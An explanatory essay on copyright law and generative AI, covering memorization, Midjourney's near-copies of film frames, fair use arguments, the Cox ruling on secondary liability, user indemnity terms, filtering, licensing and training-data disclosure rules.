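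Matthew Sag is a law professor who has long defended this kind of copying. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026) agrees with the Justice Department that training and output are distinct uses and that "cherry-picked" examples of memorization prove much less than people claim, but he finds the department "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them, and thinks it would be artificial to ignore that output when judging the training. He does not think any theory of transformative use could justify training a model that, in ordinary operation, produced infringing output in very large volumes and a large percentage of the time.

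Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, gives memorization more weight. She argues that generative models take the expression in works, not only facts or statistics about them. She cites their ability to reproduce a work as evidence, and says it distinguishes them from a search engine, which copies books to help people find them. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, makes arguments against OpenAI that do not depend on regurgitation. In its brief in the OpenAI case, it argues that training has no transformative purpose, that such a purpose would not be enough to establish fair use, and that developers harm an existing market for licences when they train without paying.

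Sag's position seems the most reasonable. The results a product regularly gives its users are evidence of why its developer copied the works, but a result that takes elaborate prompting is weak evidence. Charlesworth is right that a memorized work includes expression, but evidence from Stable Diffusion suggests that image models memorize only a small share of their training images. That makes it hard to treat reproduction as the purpose of training as a whole.

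Southen's results are not enough to defeat the fair use defence for training under Sag's test. Southen cannot say how often Midjourney returned near-copies, and Yarkoni and colleagues found that real users rarely entered the product phrases that produced copied templates. But Sag also thinks that a developer's handling of output should influence how courts view its training, and Midjourney looks worse on this point than Anthropic did in *Bartz*. Anthropic had software to keep infringing text from users, whereas Midjourney's trial version returned near-copies of film frames when prompted with one ordinary word.

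### Lyrics and "mash-ups"

*Concord v. Anthropic* could produce the first ruling on training and infringing output together. Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued in 2023. In March 2026 they asked Judge Eumi Lee in California to find that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded that the training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear.

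At a hearing on 21 October, Lee appeared open to the defence and said the model's "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not ruled by early November.

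Southen's results should be sorted the same way. A near-copy of a *Joker* frame resembles a complete lyric, while an image of a superhero in a scene that no film contains is closer to a mash-up. The comparison is imperfect because an image of a film character in a new scene may still infringe copyright.

### The cases against Midjourney

The claim that a model contains its training images is central to *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz brought in January 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. They argue that Stable Diffusion holds compressed copies of artists' works and that the model itself therefore infringes. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed the copyright claims to proceed. He accepted that a model could contain a work as a mathematical representation, but he had only to decide at that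 stage whether the claims were plausible. He left open whether the model did contain the artists' works, which they would have to prove, and whether any copying was a glitch or part of the design.

Marcus and Southen cite a spreadsheet from a lawsuit, attributed to Midjourney, that names more than 4,700 artists whose work the company is thought to have used in training. If the list is authentic, it suggests Midjourney wanted its model to respond to those names. It is much weaker evidence that the model can reproduce any particular picture, and copyright does not protect an artist's style. To prove that the weights contain their works, the artists need near-copies of their own pictures, which are probably harder to extract than famous film stills.

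The parties in *Concord Music v. Anthropic* will have to wait to find out whether their evidence is sufficient. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026) listed the summary judgment hearing for 4 November 2026, but the hearing is now due in September 2027.

Disney and Universal are better placed to use Southen's findings. They sued Midjourney in June 2025, calling it a "bottomless pit of plagiarism", and filed many comparisons between its pictures and shots from their films. Plunkett recognized much of this evidence from 2023. He reports that Southen's images feature prominently and that letters between Disney and Midjourney cite his article with Marcus several times. Southen told Plunkett he thought the case was "really strong", though he was not involved in it and had not yet read the whole filing.

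According to Plunkett's summary, the studios argue that an output that appears identical to a film image shows that Midjourney must have used the image illegally. The inference that Midjourney used the image is sound, but calling that use illegal assumes that it was not fair, which is what the court has to decide.

The studios have a more direct argument based on the output, whatever the weights contain, because copyright protects their characters as well as their frames. Midjourney would also struggle to show that a near-copy of a film frame is transformative, although a user might have a good defence for a parody. Midjourney could still argue that the user is responsible for the picture.

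A court could find that Midjourney's outputs infringe while its training is fair use. The Justice Department argues in the OpenAI case that a remedy for a small number of infringing outputs should not extend to training. Under that approach, Midjourney might have to block pictures of the studios' characters but would not have to license its training data. Southen would then not get the consent and payment he wants for artists.

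## Who answers for infringing output, and the call to disclose training data

The argument that users are responsible for what they generate is hardest to accept when the user didn't know that a picture was a copy. Marcus and Southen compare image generators with Google's image search, which provides a link that users can follow to find out who owns a picture. A generator supplies no source, and the user will naturally assume that the picture is original and free to use. When they wrote, Marcus and Southen knew of no service that warned users about particular outputs and no public tool for checking them.

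A user who asks for a plumber and gets Mario can discard the picture, but would not know to discard a copy of the unknown photographer's picture of an otter. Users will rarely receive a near-copy of a photograph that occurs only once in the training data. Researchers have extracted a few such images from Imagen, however, so a reader commenting beneath the article was too absolute in objecting that a model could not memorize one.

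Users face the greatest risk with pictures that many websites have reposted but few people could identify, such as stock photographs. The Getty portrait of Paul McCartney was probably one of these. The otter photographer's grievance is more likely to be that a developer trained on the picture without asking, which no output will reveal.

### What an unknowing user risks

In the United States, a user can infringe copyright without knowing it. The Copyright Act applies to "anyone" who directly infringes, which means personally violating one of the owner's exclusive rights, for instance by copying or distributing the work. The legal blog post *Yes, you can be sued by Midjourney for copyright infringement* points out that the owner does not have to prove intent or knowledge. Knowledge does affect the damages. Under section 504 of the Act, a court can award up to $150,000 per work against a wilful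 infringer, but as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement.

To be liable, the user must still have done the copying. Someone who typed "animated toys" can fairly object that the generator chose Woody and Buzz, but that objection does not help them if they then publish the picture, because publishing it is their own act.

Midjourney's terms add a second risk, that the company will try to recover its costs from the user. Its August 2022 terms, which Heidorn reproduced in full, already told anyone who "knowingly" infringed and cost it money that it would "come find You and collect that money from You". The Decoder reported this clause as new on 26 December 2023, but the actual addition, made just before Christmas, was a rule against using the service to try to violate intellectual property rights, under threat of legal action or a permanent ban. Open Terms Archive's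 *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements* notes that the company had previously threatened legal action only over infringement that cost it money. Marcus and Southen complained that the new rule could deter people from testing the system, and that AI companies were placing an "excessive, unusual, and insufficiently explained burden" on users.

The current terms are harder on innocent users. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 27 May, no longer include the threat against people who knowingly infringe. Every user now agrees, as far as the law permits, to cover Midjourney's costs, including lawyers' fees, from third-party claims related to that person's use of the service or its images. There is no exception for users who did not know an image was infringing, and Midjourney gives no warranty that its images are non-infringing. The 2022 terms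 included a notice to copyright owners that images might be "unintentionally similar" to protected works, but Midjourney has since removed it. As written, the current terms could require a user who innocently received a near-copy to pay for Midjourney's legal defense.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced Copyright Shield in November 2023, a promise to indemnify some customers, or cover their costs, if they were sued for infringement. Proskauer's *OpenAI’s Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI-Created Content* describes it as part of a wider trend among AI providers. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the indemnity for API customers, who build OpenAI's models into their own products, covers claims that the output infringes. It does not apply if the customer or its users knew or should have known of the infringement. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies'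 terms, counts six exceptions, including one for trademark claims.

This protection is much more useful for a stock photograph that customers wouldn't recognize than for Mario, because most customers should recognize him and Nintendo also protects him by trademark. It would not obviously help an ordinary person who asks ChatGPT for a picture of toys, since that person is not an API customer.

### Who makes the copy

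Disney and Universal regard Midjourney as the direct infringer. In their *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* with Midjourney (2025), a filing in which each side set out its case, the studios call the service a "virtual vending machine" that itself reproduces, displays and distributes their characters. Midjourney replies that users prompt the tool and have made more than a billion images, most of them unrelated to the studios. It adds that many pictures of the studios' characters are commentary or noncommercial fan art, and that the studios never used its procedure for reporting infringing images. According to Blaze Media, OpenAI similarly told the US Copyright Office in October 2023 that the analysis of infringing output "starts with the user".

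The legal question is whether Midjourney engaged in "volitional conduct", which roughly means that it caused the copying itself rather than merely running a machine that others used to copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on its central servers, and an appeals court in New York held that the customer who ordered the recording made the copy.

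That precedent helps Midjourney most when the user names the film, because someone who asks for Joaquin Phoenix's Joker has chosen the subject, much as a cable customer chooses a programme. But a user who types "screencap" and receives Iron Man has chosen neither the character nor the film. Southen's prompts without names are therefore useful evidence that Midjourney, which also chose its training data, is the direct infringer.

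### The *Cox* decision

If a court decides that users make the copies, the studios will have to rely on secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement. It takes two forms. Contributory liability applies to a company that intends people to use its service to infringe. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer.

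The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability on 25 March 2026. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Record companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement in roughly two years, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion because Cox kept serving customers it knew to be infringing. The Court reversed the finding of liability. It held that knowledge is not enough, and that a copyright owner can prove the necessary intent in only two ways:

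- Inducement: the company actively encouraged infringement, for example by marketing its software as a tool for it.
- A tailored service: the service has no substantial or commercially significant use except infringement.

Midjourney asked for judgment on the studios' contributory infringement claim in July (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). It argued that nothing shows it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios answered in August that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which leaves room for claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). They also said that the motion did not address vicarious liability and that their complaints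 were "replete" with allegations of intent (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney replied that the law requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement and that the studios had alleged none (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). Judge John Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

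Courts have ruled both ways in other AI cases. In August 2026 Judge Stein refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new theories of contributory liability against Microsoft. The newspapers had already abandoned their earlier contributory claim, which *Cox* foreclosed, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). But a claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA survived. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models allegedly included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books. The ruling depended on that specific function, and the studios would need to identify a comparable one in Midjourney.

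The studios probably cannot show that Midjourney is tailored to infringement, because people use it for many other things. Southen's results do not help them much with inducement either, since a model can return film frames even if nobody at the company encouraged users to ask for them. Vicarious liability looks more promising. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the complaint, the studios say that Midjourney can exclude works from its training data and control its subscribers' prompts. Midjourney reserves the right to ban any user for any reason and blocks some prompts automatically. The studios would still have to prove a direct financial benefit. In *Cox*, the appeals court rejected vicarious liability because it found no such benefit, and Midjourney may likewise argue that subscribers pay the same fee whatever images they generate.

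If claims of direct and secondary liability against Midjourney both failed, the studios would have to sue its users one by one. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Cox* that suing individuals "does little to stem the tide" of online infringement. Disney could afford to try, but the otter photographer probably lacks the money and would not know whom to sue.

### Filters, removal and licensing

Marcus and Southen want developers to prevent infringement when they assemble training data, by documenting their sources, using only properly licensed material, including artists' work only with their consent, and paying them. Their model is music streaming, which pays publishers and artists and came after the courts shut down the file-sharing service Napster.

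They consider filters an incomplete substitute. A developer can easily block the word "Batman", but a user can describe him without the name, and online guides already explained how to get around DALL-E 3's restrictions. Filters also block harmless requests, such as one a friend of theirs made to Bing for "a toilet in a desolate sun baked landscape". Removing works after a complaint is also hard, because the developer would have to retrain the model at great expense. Midjourney's takedown procedure can remove a generated image from its site, but the model can still produce another.

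Their practical objections are stronger against filtering prompts than against checking finished pictures. A developer that has kept its training images could compare each new picture with them before showing it to the user. This could catch a copied picture of an otter as readily as a copied film frame, without anyone having to recognize either. It would miss some partial copies and most pictures of familiar characters in new poses. Midjourney has shown that it can block some output. The studios say it refused to animate some images of their characters after launching its video feature, then removed this protection about two months later.

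No filter would meet their ethical objection that developers should not train commercially on people's work without consent. Meeting it would require licensing, and David Holz's reply has some force on that point. He told Forbes that no registry of image owners exists, that images carry no ownership data, and that nobody can automatically trace a picture found online to its owner. The policy organization Open Future concedes that "Holz does have a point" in *Copyright has a discovery problem* (2024), its response to the IEEE Spectrum article, but treats the difficulty as a reason to build better systems for looking up a work's copyright status and clearing the rights.

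The lack of a registry makes permission difficult to obtain, but it does not amount to permission. This excuse is weakest for Southen's own examples, such as *Toy Story*, because their owners are easy to identify without a registry.

Cost is a more serious obstacle. Midjourney says that a state-of-the-art model needs billions of images and that no market exists for data on that scale. If, hypothetically, a developer paid ten cents each for two billion images, it would owe $200 million, plus the cost of finding the owners. An artist with 500 pictures in the set would receive $50. That would hardly make up for lost commissions, but at a much higher price, perhaps only the largest companies could afford to train models. Marcus and Southen accept that models trained without copyrighted material may produce worse results.

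Large copyright owners can negotiate their own deals. Disney agreed to let OpenAI's Sora and ChatGPT Images generate its characters, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. That agreement shows that there is a licensing market for famous characters, but it is poor evidence of one for billions of pictures by little-known artists.

### What disclosure would tell an artist

Artists cannot refuse consent or ask for payment if they do not know that a developer used their work. The fullest disclosure so far is confidential. On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. According to PayAuthors, the company must copy them, with captions and other records, into cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers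 and experts. A named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney has left nothing out.

The order covers V6, so the studios' experts should be able to determine whether the *Joker* frame was in its training data, and perhaps whether it came from the film or a trailer. Artists outside the case will learn nothing unless the evidence becomes public. Even the artists suing Midjourney had to fight for much less information. In *Discovery Dispute Midjourney filtering of data*, a December 2025 court filing, they complained that the company had given only "high-level descriptions" of how it filtered its data.

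Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act also requires public disclosure, but in far less detail: developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets and list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. An artist might learn that a developer scraped a popular portfolio site heavily and infer that it probably took their pictures too, but an artist's own small website would rarely make the list. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, as V6 was.

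California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a general description of their datasets. The description must identify the sources or owners of the datasets, and state whether the datasets include copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. An artist could learn that a company trained on copyrighted work, but not whose work it was. For Midjourney, this disclosure adds little to what Holz told Forbes.

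Developers could disclose which images they trained on without republishing them. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a public list of links to captioned images, and in 2022 the company Spawning opened a website called Have I Been Trained? where artists could search that list for their own work. A match showed that a picture was in the dataset. To find out whether the model had memorized it, someone would still have to try to extract it from the model.
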